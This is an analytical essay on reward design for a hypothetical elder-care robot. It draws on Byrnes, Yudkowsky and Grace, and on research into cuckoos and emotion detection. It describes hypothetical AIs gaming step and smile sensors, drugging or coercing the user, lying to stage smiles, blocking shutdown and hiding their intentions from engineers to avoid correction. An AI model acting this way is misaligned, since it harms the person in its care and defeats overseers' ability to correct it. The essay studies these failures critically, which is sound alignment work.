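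This uncertainty also means that a robot could come out of training with a real concern for Marta. But nothing in the rewards favours that result, and understanding what the designers wanted doesn't produce it. Byrnes borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created us and meant us to eat our children. We would understand what they intended and still refuse to do it.

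### The fitness tracker and the paint shaker

Byrnes applied this reasoning to Silver and Sutton's fitness agent in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In an invented example, Marta walks 3,000 steps on a good day, and the robot might get her to 4,000 with patience and new shoes. Strapped to a paint shaker that jolts it three times a second, her tracker would register 259,200 steps a day, which is why a strong planner would think of doing this.

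A tracker that checks for warm skin and a pulse would defeat the paint shaker, but it would not help in another of Byrnes's examples, in which the AI forces the user into endless cardio training on pain of death and prevents her from switching the AI off. Her steps are real, and the tracker counts them correctly. Byrnes makes a similar point about sleep. The reward's definition of sleep might include sleep under drugs that the AI has forced on her.

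Taken in that order, these examples suggest that better detection can replace a harmless fraud with a harmful one, though Byrnes doesn't say so. An AI that can fool the sensor doesn't need to touch the person. If it can no longer fool the sensor, the remaining ways to cheat act on her body, and those are worse for her. Marta would much rather lose her tracker to a paint shaker than be forced to walk around the block at night. Better detection is still an improvement if it blocks so many ways of cheating that honest help scores best.

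Happiness signals have the same weakness, since an AI can force people to give more of them or modify people so that they do. Byrnes thinks it could force favourable feedback as well. He also doubts that letting feedback adjust how the measures combine would help. He describes a system that sets weights on a hundred measurements, from body mass index to Facebook likes, as a "100-dimensional snake pit", and argues that if every possible setting rewards dangerous behaviour, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

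That conclusion depends on every setting being bad. Byrnes supports this with examples and a challenge, but he doesn't prove it. He invites anybody to write a reward function for human well-being, and says he will explain how an AI could game it. He also admits that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misread it. He thinks a reward function that would produce a compassionate AI probably exists, although he expects it to look nothing like theirs.

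### The most face-like face

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Grace's essay on Twitter with a short list that included "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted AIs can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result isn't very much like a human face.

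Some readers thought this was confused, because face generators don't look for the most face-like image. One commenter set a well-known generator to the point its model treats as most typical and posted the result, an ordinary human face. Another replied that the most typical output is the wrong goal, because someone who wants to write a really good essay doesn't care which essay is most probable. They need a judge of essays that stays accurate even on essays unlike any it has seen.

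The generator on Grace's website was trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real photos from generated ones while the generator learns to make images that pass as real. The discriminator resembles a reward function. One commenter predicted that the faces would turn strange if the discriminator stopped training and the generator continued. If so, an AI whose reward comes from a fixed detector has the same problem, because its planner keeps improving while the detector stays the same.

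In the same discussion, someone defended Grace by saying she had claimed only that learned models don't leave out essentials such as the nose, not that face detectors can withstand this kind of search. The defence is fair, and Soares's objection still holds, because he and Grace were answering different questions. His is more relevant to a robot with a cue-based reward. But a robot in a flat can't control every pixel its camera records, so it couldn't produce many of the strangest high-scoring images unless it learned to hold a picture up to the camera.

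### Cuckoos and the birds that feed them

Animals have long staged cues for one another. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, made famous the finding that an exaggerated artificial stimulus can work better than the natural one. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes a later example in which experimenters made a model egg, slightly larger and more finely speckled than a real one, that herring gulls preferred to their own.

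In 1984 John Krebs and Richard Dawkins linked such weaknesses to the skill of reading others. A dog that is about to bite draws back its lips, so other dogs benefit from retreating when they see bared teeth. Once they do, a dog can drive them away by baring its teeth without biting. Krebs and Dawkins called these skills mind-reading and manipulation, and argued that each drives the evolution of the other.

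The common cuckoo is the best-documented case. A cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler, and the newly hatched chick pushes out the other eggs and chicks. It then needs as much food as a whole brood, but its foster parents see only one mouth. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) found in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls* that the chick's size isn't enough to explain how it gets fed. They put single blackbird and thrush chicks, which are about as big as a cuckoo chick, into warbler nests, and the warblers brought them much less food than they bring a cuckoo.

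The difference was in how fast the chicks called. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood about 3.6 times, and a single cuckoo chick 5.6 times. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside a blackbird or thrush chick, the warbler parents fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. It was reasonable for the parents to bring more food when they heard more calling, but one chick could exploit this by calling faster than a real brood does.

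Cuckoo chicks also beg differently in dunnock nests than in warbler nests. In *A host-race difference in begging calls of nestling cuckoos Cuculus canorus*, Madden and Davies (2006) moved chicks between nests and found that the difference develops through experience and is not fixed in the genes. A chick seems to learn whichever call gets it fed, which is closer to reinforcement learning than an inherited call would be.

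Other cuckoos use a visual version. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes a chick that shows its foster parents a wing patch the same colour as the inside of its mouth, as if there were another chick in the nest. According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the patches don't look much like mouths, but chicks got less food when the researchers painted the patches black.

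Better detection helps hosts, but where hosts have become better at spotting foreign eggs, cuckoos have tended to produce better forgeries. A University of Cambridge research group reports that fairy-wrens in Australia abandon cuckoo chicks at 40 per cent of nests, and that females get better at recognising these chicks as they gain experience with their own young. They are more likely to reject a chick whose begging call sounds wrong. Most European hosts reject eggs that look unlike their own, and Davies reports that the cuckoos that use those hosts lay eggs that match reasonably well. Dunnocks do not reject foreign eggs, and the cuckoos that use them lay brown speckled eggs among the dunnocks' plain blue ones.

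Suspicion also has a price, which Davies and his colleagues worked out for reed warblers. A warbler that never rejects an egg raises four chicks if there is no cuckoo and none if there is. One that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time. Counting those mistakes and the eggs it breaks, it ends up with an average of 1.75 eggs if there was a cuckoo and 3.6 if there wasn't. If *q* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting pays when

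1.75*q* + 3.6(1 − *q*) > 4(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above about 19 per cent. Cuckoos used 22 per cent of the nests at the study site in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986, and the warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs. When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected 56 per cent. Context made them more suspicious, as it might with a robot that had seen Marta take three times her normal dose. A detector that distrusts smiles will sometimes dismiss a happy afternoon as a fake, and this is worth putting up with only if fakes are common. How common they are depends on the planner, so a detector that is suspicious enough for a weak AI may be far too trusting for a strong one.

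An exaggerated signal has to suit its receiver. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo calls at the nests of barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely lay in swallow nests. They expected the swallows to bring more food, but the males brought less than when they heard swallow chicks or nothing, and the females brought less when the calls came from cuckoos raised by warblers. To use such a signal, an AI would need to know, or find out by trial, what its own detector responds to.

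The comparison fails in one important respect, because the cuckoo and the warbler are different animals, while the perceiver and the manipulator in Marta's robot are parts of one system. A warbler that feeds a cuckoo loses its own brood, so natural selection favours warblers that are harder to fool. When the robot's planner stages a smile, the detector responds, the reward arrives and the robot loses nothing. Marta bears the loss, but she has no part in designing the next detector, so the pressure to improve it has to come from the engineers. Unlike warblers, they can open up both parts and test one against the other before the robot meets anybody. The bird example therefore shows that fakes can outdo the real thing and that better detection can lead to better fakes, but not which side would win inside an AI.

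### Too weak, too closely watched or too expensive

An AI may lack the power to stage anything serious, and Yudkowsky agrees that a weak one would have to please people. But a commenter on his post pointed out that if an AI wants as many smiles as possible, the few it can get from its programmers now are trivial compared with what it could make later, so its main reason for behaving well would be to win their trust. It might even announce that it had understood the morality behind the smiles. Good behaviour from a weak AI is then poor evidence of what it wants. This applies only to a system that plans far ahead and understands its situation. A less sophisticated one would use the morphine without waiting, and Ines would notice.

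Silver and Sutton rely on that kind of noticing, and Byrnes accepts that it works today. Programmers train an agent, switch it off if they don't like what it does, and change the reward. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent learned to spin in circles collecting points while its boat was on fire. Byrnes suggests the programmers could then reward it for passing waypoints along the course. He expects this method to produce impressive and profitable systems for quite a while. It stops working when an AI plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and plan around it, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. There might be warning signs first, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but he expects programmers to train those away and believe they have solved the problem.

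This is the least certain step in the pessimistic case. It requires the AI to become good at hiding its intentions before people have learned enough from its failures to build a better reward. One reason to expect this, which Byrnes gives, is that people can correct visible misbehaviour without understanding its cause. That is plausible, but it relies on a prediction about how engineers will act as well as how AI will develop.

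Designers could also make the reward short-term, so that the AI optimizes only for the next hour. Grace points out that someone who wants only to win a timed chess game has no reason to accumulate resources. Byrnes agrees that a short horizon might reduce the danger of elaborate plots, but says it gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton wanted. A short horizon would also do little to prevent simpler kinds of staging. Physiotherapy takes weeks to make Marta feel better and a tablet takes twenty minutes, so a robot that looks only an hour ahead has more reason to choose the tablet.

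A different objection is that helping may be easier for the AI. Many unpleasant people behave decently because it is in their interest, and Grace thinks incentives could keep some imperfect AIs in line too, though probably fewer as they become more capable. Byrnes answers a similar argument with a historical example. Europeans in the Americas could have profited by trading with the people who lived there, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Incentives keep an AI helpful only while helping benefits it more than the alternatives, and a more powerful AI has better alternatives.

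Greater ability also makes helping easier, since a robot that could invent a new sedative might also be able to mend a hip. But the balance tips towards staging because real welfare limits how much a person smiles. Even on an excellent day, Marta naps, concentrates on the crossword and misses her late husband. A reward that rises with every extra smile will therefore favour something other than an excellent day, just as 5.6 calls a second beat the 3.6 of a real brood. Designers could cap the reward at the level of a good ordinary day, which would leave the robot no reason to go beyond it. But a sedated day that reached the cap would score as well as a good one and might be easier to arrange.

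All of this assumes a planner that searches hard. Grace doubts that useful AI has to work that way. She imagines a system made of a huge number of reflexes that reliably tidies a house without looking for strange new ways to do it, and she thinks customers might prefer such systems if relentless ones kept causing trouble. Such a robot would stage Marta's smiles only in ways it had stumbled on. Byrnes has a different machine in mind, one that can invent technologies and so must be good at finding methods that nobody has shown it.

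## How much faces, bodies and context reveal about welfare

Suppose for now that nobody is trying to fool the robot. It is watching Marta on an ordinary afternoon, and it sees and hears better than any nurse. How much it can learn about her welfare depends on how reliably her outward signs indicate her feelings, and how reliably her feelings indicate her welfare. She might smile without feeling pleasure, or enjoy the afternoon even though her life is going badly. Better perception can help the robot judge her feelings, but how those feelings relate to her welfare is mostly a philosophical question.

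Experiments on the first link are direct evidence about what human faces reveal, because the robot would be looking at the same faces as the psychologists. They are only an analogy for how a brain-like AGI would use that information.

### How often happy people smile

Many people, and some software companies, assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger, so an observer can infer the feeling from the face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption against the research literature. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

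Reliability, in their terms, means that people who feel the emotion usually make the face. Specificity means that people who don't feel it usually don't. A detector that rewards the robot when Marta smiles needs both, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) ÷ P(smile)

The left-hand side is the chance that Marta is happy given that she is smiling, which is what the robot needs to estimate. The first term on the right is reliability. Poor specificity means that she also smiles when she isn't happy, which raises P(smile) and so lowers the chance on the left.

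People often feel an emotion without making the face predicted for it. Barrett and colleagues report an analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people in which participants made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. By the standard they adopted, 20 to 40 per cent counts as weak evidence of reliability and 70 per cent or more as strong evidence.

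*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later and stricter analysis, found that people showed the complete predicted expression in an average of 13% of emotional episodes, counting only expressions that coders had scored muscle by muscle. Including partial expressions raised the average to 23%. The correlation between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression was 0.30.

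Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*. They point out that an association of this size is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology.

The two sides are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and faces go together. But its square is 0.09, so in a simple linear model the face accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in what people felt, which reveals little about how one person feels at a given moment. In the wider dispute, the numbers fit neither of the caricatures Byrnes describes in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, which are that every everyday emotion word matches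 exactly one innate program of behaviour and that facial expressions are pure social convention.

Researchers know less about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without the feeling. That rate greatly affects how much a detector can infer from a smile. Suppose Marta is happy half the time and smiles in 35 per cent of her happy moments. If she also smiles in 10 per cent of her other moments, there is a 78 per cent chance that she is happy when she smiles. If she smiles in 30 per cent of them, because she is polite, the chance falls to 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance without seeing her face.

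People can deliberately make the smile that many take as the mark of real happiness. In this smile, called a Duchenne smile, the muscle around the eye also contracts, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes. Looking for it therefore wouldn't reliably expose Marta's brave smiles. Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. In the first, only 8 of 55 produced a Duchenne smile, all of them during a social interaction, and in the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether the fighters were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were. Similarly, Marta may smile more at a nurse she finds tiring than while enjoying a crossword.

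None of these figures is an upper limit on what a machine could detect. Most of the studies looked for facial expressions that psychologists had described in advance, and a person's happiness may show in ways that no theory lists. Barrett and colleagues themselves think facial movements carry information whose meaning varies with the person and the situation.

### Millions of faces

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) and colleagues at Google studied faces in everyday life. They asked people to watch video clips and mark which of 28 expressions they saw, then trained a neural network to predict those marks. They ran the network on 6 million public videos from 144 countries, more than human coders could manage, and used other networks to identify what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display.

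Sixteen kinds of facial expression went with particular situations around the world. Faces that people associate with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, for example, and triumphant faces in videos of sport. Seventy per cent of these associations were the same across 12 regions. The networks identifying the situations might also have been using the faces, so the team analysed half of the videos using only titles and descriptions to identify the situation, and found the same pattern (Cowen and Prasad, 2021, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*).

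So facial expressions in ordinary life are far from random. But the 70 per cent measures how similar the regions are, not how often the network was right about feelings, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The sample also consists of people who appear in videos that somebody chose to post. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies of the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who gather much of their food from the wild. It reports little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in faces. The two results are compatible, because the first concerns when people make facial expressions and the second concerns how people interpret them. A detector that learns one group's interpretations could still misread another group.

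A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), did ask people about their feelings. Volunteers filmed themselves watching short videos of things like births, accidents and pets, then reported which of 34 emotions they had felt and how strongly. The study collected 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos.

A statistical model used a single American's face to predict the feelings that Americans reported on average for a video, but the correlation was only 0.26. With a single Japanese participant's face, it was 0.14. When the researchers averaged the faces of many people watching the same video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80.

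Averaging works because individual quirks cancel out. If one face captures a share *s* of the relevant variation, the average of *N* faces captures

*Ns* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*)

For the Americans *s* was 0.145, so ten faces capture about 63 per cent. Averaging faces can therefore help show whether audiences enjoy a film, but Marta is only one person. The robot could average over many of her afternoons, but that removes only the errors that vary from day to day. If she always smiles at the nurse, however she feels, averaging ten visits will not remove that error.

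Adjusting for how expressive people are looks more promising. When Cowen and colleagues applied a model trained on American faces to Japanese participants, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.01 with the feelings they reported, largely because they moved their faces less. After the researchers rescaled expressions to what was typical in each country, the correlation rose to 0.67. A robot that had lived with Marta for a year could presumably adjust for her similarly, learning that a slight movement of her mouth means as much as another person's grin.

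But these faces were probably easier to read than Marta's, since she often hides her feelings. Some participants in pilot versions had reported holding back their reactions, so the final instructions told everyone to use their faces expressively and react in a way that would let others understand their feelings.

### What counts as the right answer

Every accuracy score compares a machine's output with something researchers treat as the truth, but no instrument measures feelings independently of human judgement. Barrett and colleagues argue that what researchers call accuracy in this field is agreement between human judgements, whether made by the person being studied, an observer or the scientist.

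The cheapest way to collect labelled faces is to ask people to pose an emotion. Posed faces match the textbook versions much better than spontaneous ones do, so a system trained on them learns what people commonly think happiness looks like. It might do well on other posed faces but badly on the expressions Marta makes in her kitchen. Accuracy also drops in less controlled conditions when software only has to identify facial muscle movements. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing images, but accuracy was below 83 per cent in a 2017 competition with less controlled images. Software has improved since then, but tests on controlled images can still overstate how well it will work elsewhere.

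Observers' judgements are easier to collect in large numbers. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries imitated the expressions in 4,659 photographs and rated what each expression conveyed, using 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers used a neural network to identify 28 distinct dimensions in the answers. The ratings show in detail what faces mean to people, but not what anybody was feeling, because the participants were copying photographs.

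Observer labels are particularly bad for testing superhuman perception. Suppose Marta smiles in 100 clips but is hiding pain in 15 of them, and a panel of observers labels all 100 as happy. Measured against those labels, a detector that classified every clip correctly would score 85 per cent, while one that made the same mistakes as the panel would score 100. Engineers who relied on these scores would choose the less accurate detector for Marta.

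Self-reports come closer to the feeling, but people can have an emotion without noticing it or being able to put it into words, and Marta tells the nurse that she's fine. Even honest ratings are noisy, which limits how well any detector can appear to do. If two ratings of the same feeling correlate at *R* and their errors are random, a detector that tracked the feeling perfectly would correlate with a single rating at only √*R*, or about 0.71 when *R* is 0.5. A low correlation between faces and reports could therefore be due to uninformative faces, noisy reports or both. Cowen and colleagues could correct for this noise when predicting group averages, but not for individuals, because they didn't know how reliably people rate their own feelings.

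Scientists sometimes assume which emotion is present. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and described the babies' scowls as anger. Some of the same researchers later concluded that these facial movements went with distress in general. This mistake might not matter much for Marta's robot, since it mainly needs to know whether she is having a good or bad time.

### Heartbeats and sweat

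Bodily measures only partly avoid the problem of labels. A machine can count heartbeats without anybody's opinion, but somebody still has to say which feeling the heartbeats went with. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies covering 8,443 participants. The researchers in those studies tried to provoke anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state while recording measures such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating.

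Emotions changed the body, but not in a distinct pattern for each one. Heart rate rose on average in anger, fear, sadness and happiness alike. The changes also differed a good deal between studies of the same emotion. A program used to identify emotions from the measurements correctly identified anger fairly often, but it labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often. For happiness, the average bodily change was about a third of a standard deviation. When Siegel and colleagues assumed severe publication bias, meaning that weak results were much less likely to be published, this estimate fell by 44 per cent.

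Most studies had recorded only a few measures, so more than half of the values in the program's data were missing and the researchers had to estimate them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that existing bodily measures may be too crude or incomplete to detect patterns that depend on the situation. Continuous recording of one person might do better, and Marta's robot would have enough time to do it.

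The robot also needs only to tell pleasure from displeasure, which is easier than telling fear from anger. Siegel and colleagues left that simpler distinction for a separate report. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites earlier research that connects heart rate, the startle reflex and facial muscle activity with how pleasant an emotion is, and skin conductance and pupil size with how aroused the person is. The link between heart rate and pleasantness is a little puzzling, because heart rate rose in both happiness and fear. A robot that relied on skin conductance and pupil size might be unable to tell whether Marta was excited about winning a prize or afraid of a burglar.

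### Real, faked and hidden pain

The best evidence that machines can see what people miss comes from research on pain. In *Automatic Decoding of Facial Movement Reveals Deceptive Pain Expressions*, Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues (2014) filmed volunteers while they had an arm in painfully cold water, and also while they faked pain with the arm in warmer water. The researchers controlled the water, which was a much better guide to whether the pain was real than an observer's opinion. PsyPost's *Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* reports that 205 people watched the recordings over two experiments. They couldn't tell real pain from faked pain better than chance, and after training they were right only 55 per cent of the time. A computer system that measured facial movements was right 85 per cent of the time.

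Bartlett and colleagues note that two motor pathways control the face. One runs below the cortex and drives spontaneous expressions, while the other starts in the cortex and controls deliberate ones. UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people* explains that the way the fakers' faces moved over time gave them away, rather than any single muscle. According to the University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014), people "either cannot or do not extract" these signals.

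This supports the optimistic view of perception. The faces contained information that even trained observers missed, and a system from 2014 could use much of it. Current systems might do considerably better.

An accuracy of 85 per cent is less useful in Marta's flat than it sounds, because faked pain is rare there. Suppose 5 per cent of her pained expressions are fake, and the detector classifies 85 per cent of both real and fake ones correctly. Out of 1,000 pained expressions, it would catch about 43 of the 50 fake ones but also dismiss about 143 of the 950 real ones. So roughly three-quarters of the pain it rejects as fake would be real. Marta is also more likely to hide pain than to fake it, and a system that can detect fake pain won't necessarily detect pain hidden behind a smile.

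Hidden feelings are supposed to show in micro-expressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. In *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures, and asked them to respond with either a genuine or a deceptive expression. The researchers then examined 697 expressions frame by frame. Only about 2 per cent contained a micro-expression, and about a fifth of the participants produced any.

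Longer slips were more common than micro-expressions. Every participant showed at least one expression that didn't fit the emotion they were supposed to be displaying, and these expressions lasted too long to meet the usual definition of a micro-expression. A very fast camera would therefore add less than one might expect, since many people don't show micro-expressions. Watching a whole conversation patiently and closely might help more. But an observer would still have to interpret an expression that doesn't fit a smile. Marta might wince because her hip hurts, or because the nurse has just mentioned the price of parking.

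### What the situation adds

People routinely use context to interpret faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors made varied faces for the same emotion, and they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Observers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. This confirms that context changes what people see in a face, but it can't show that context makes them more accurate about feelings, because the actors were performing.

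In the 2024 study by Cowen and colleagues, ratings of amusement across the videos from English-language and Japanese participants correlated at 0.92 after correction for noise. Context, in this case which video somebody is watching, is therefore a good guide to how people generally feel about it. Faces added information about individuals, since about 70 per cent of the variation in reported feelings that facial expressions explained was not shared with other viewers.

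If the robot knows that Ines has phoned, it can guess that Marta is pleased, as most mothers would be, but it may need to see Marta's face to find out that they quarrelled. A system that combined context with facial expressions and knew Marta's habits could probably read her feelings much better than the studies of isolated faces suggest. It is hard to say how much better, because nobody has a perfect record of anyone's feelings to test it against.

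### When bliss isn't welfare

Now suppose the robot reads Marta's feelings perfectly. Although she has refused it, the robot gives her a drug that keeps her awake and blissful for the rest of her life. Whether this is good for her depends on what welfare is.

Hedonists count only pleasant experience, so in their view Marta is doing extremely well, better than on any afternoon with the crossword. They can still object that the robot frightened her at first and devastated Ines, and that forcing drugs on people may be wrong even when it benefits them. But none of these objections implies that Marta is now badly off.

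According to desire theories, Marta's welfare depends on whether she gets what she wants. She wanted to refuse the drug, walk without a stick and see her daughter, so the robot has seriously harmed her. The harm is less clear if the drug also changes her wishes, so that she now wants only the next dose. Some desire theorists respond by counting only the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. That probably excludes a craving the robot gave her. But it makes the designers' task harder, because the robot would have to estimate what Marta would want in circumstances that may never occur.

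Objective-list theories count goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement whether or not the person wants or enjoys them, and often include pleasure too. The drugged Marta has a great deal of pleasure and almost none of the other goods. On most versions, she would be badly off even if she had asked for the drug, although the robot would then at least have respected her choice.

The best-known argument against hedonism is about a similar choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Once inside, they would believe the events were real. Nozick expected readers to refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do and are. If he is right, something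 besides experience matters to us.

A refusal might have other causes, however. Someone could turn the machine down because her children need her, which is not a judgement about her own welfare, or because she prefers the life she already has. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Nearly half chose to stay. This weakens the argument that everybody values contact with reality, although about half would still give up a familiar life to have it. Marta's case also differs from Nozick's because the robot overruled her choice, while his customers are free to make their own.

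Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that Sympathy Reward, which rewards an AI for the pleasure it perceives in other people, would by itself push the AI towards outcomes like Marta's. He expects it to produce, roughly, a general desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, however that comes about. A powerful planner would therefore look for whatever produces the most pleasure, which is probably not ordinary life. Byrnes imagines that it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or even kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, a hypothetical kind of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible.

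As with Yudkowsky's perfect smile detector, the AI needn't be mistaken about anything. The people on the drips, or at least Marta on her better drug, really would feel wonderful. A more accurate pleasure detector would rule out smiling statues and forced grins, but it would also help the AI find the right dose.

The step from the reward to the desire is again the least secure. A committed hedonist might also welcome part of the result, and Byrnes says that maximum bliss isn't the worst possible future. But he wants people to be able to go on living normal lives if they'd like to, and he thinks the vast majority of people would agree.

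Most people feel sympathy but don't drug their mothers to make them happy. Byrnes's explanation is that humans also have Approval Reward, which he thinks leads people to take pride in being decent, follow social norms and respect what others want. Ines would be ashamed to ignore her mother's refusal, no matter how happy the drug made her mother. Byrnes would give an AI both rewards, but he finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict, and the effects of the two together harder still.

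He sets out his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist worries that an AI that wants admiration would brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that pride doesn't require a real audience. Some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, and this gives them no reason to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist.

Designers who reject hedonism could also change which cues they use. If friendship and achievement are good for Marta in themselves, some of the evidence is easier to see than her feelings. The robot can notice how often Ines visits and whether Marta has gone back to her choir. If what matters is that Marta gets what she wants, the robot should attend to what she asks for, what she refuses and what she chooses again when she is free to stop. These cues will usually agree with her smile. They conflict with it over the drug,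 and even a perfect recording of Marta wouldn't show the designers which to reward.

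## Whether the reward depends on the sign or on what the AI believes

Marta smiles at the visiting nurse even when her hip hurts, and a robot that has been in her flat for a year has noticed this. One afternoon the robot falsely tells her that the nurse is watching over a video link, and Marta sits up and smiles at the screen. The robot knows that it staged this smile, but whether that knowledge affects its behaviour depends on what its reward function takes as input.

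Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Marta is happy half the time and smiles in 35 per cent of her happy moments and 10 per cent of the others. Suppose also that a heat pad on her hip makes her happy 70 per cent of the time, and that the lie about the nurse makes her smile 95 per cent of the time, whether or not she is happy.

| What the robot does | Chance that Marta smiles | Chance that she is happy |
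|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5% | 50% |
| Fetches a heat pad | 27.5% | 70% |
| Lies about the nurse | 95% | 50% |

If the reward depends on Marta's smile, the robot gets the most reward by lying. A belief-based reward depends instead on how likely the robot thinks it is that Marta is happy, so the robot gets more reward from the heat pad than from lying.

Someone who saw only the smile would put the chance that she is happy at 78 per cent. The robot also remembers the lie. Marta would have smiled just as often if she were miserable, so by Bayes' rule the smile leaves the robot's belief where it started:

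P(happy | smile, lie) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ 0.95 = 0.5

The lie therefore earns no more than doing nothing.

So superhuman perception has opposite effects in the two designs, at least for staged cues. The robot's knowledge of Marta's manners helps it think of the lie. If the reward depends on her smile, nothing then reduces the reward for lying, but if it depends on what the robot believes, the same knowledge prevents the lie from earning any reward. The second design, however, assumes that engineers can connect a reward function to a belief, which nobody has done for a brain-like AGI.

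Yudkowsky made a similar point to Shane Legg in the comments under *Magical Categories*. Legg had argued that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to confuse smiling faces with happy people. Yudkowsky answered that this counts against Hibbard's proposal, because Hibbard wanted smiles to reinforce the AI's behaviour, and an AI that can tell smiles from happiness will go on pursuing smiles. Yudkowsky was a little too confident, since an AI's reward history doesn't settle exactly what it will want, but he was right that knowing the difference gives the AI no reason to prefer happiness. Legg had already conceded something close to this, so they disagreed less than the exchange suggests.

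### Rewards that read thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the AI's visible actions and the state of the world, and not on what the AI is thinking. The smile-based reward is behaviorist in this sense, and so are points for winning at Go. The reward models that companies train on human ratings of chatbot answers are also behaviorist, because they score only the text and not what went on inside the chatbot.

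People get rewards all the time that depend on what they believe, not on a sign they perceive. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives the example of realising that a confusing remark an important person made an hour ago was a compliment. You feel pleased, although nothing new has happened except the thought. Sympathy works like this too, since news that a distant friend is ill hurts even though you can't see or hear them.

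Byrnes expects behaviorist rewards to go wrong because some lies go uncaught. Suppose the robot loses reward whenever Marta discovers that it has lied to her. She will miss some lies, so "don't get caught lying" is a better guide to the robot's rewards than "don't lie", and training favours the better guide. Punishing the robot more often may only improve its judgement about which lies are safe. Byrnes compares this to buying a lousy scone, after which he concludes that this particular scone was bad and still likes good scones. A robot that Ines catches in a lie might likewise conclude that this particular lie was bad.

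A sharper detector would catch more lies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the AI they train, which is roughly what the optimists about perception hope for. Byrnes accepts that this might keep the AI from sliding as far, but says the detector would still miss some lies, so the AI would still learn to want to avoid getting caught. That conclusion seems too strong if the remaining gaps are so rare that the AI never comes across one in training. Byrnes concedes that training doesn't always find the strategy that earns the most reward.

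He illustrates the alternative with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An all-powerful being offers him a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens, and in return his spouse would get a small bubble tea. The aliens are too far away for anyone on Earth to observe, and nobody would find out. He refuses, and he thinks he does so because he would know what he had done. Whenever he thought about the aliens, his reward function would make him feel awful. An AI with a behaviorist reward would not feel this, because its reward function has no access to what the AI knows about the aliens.

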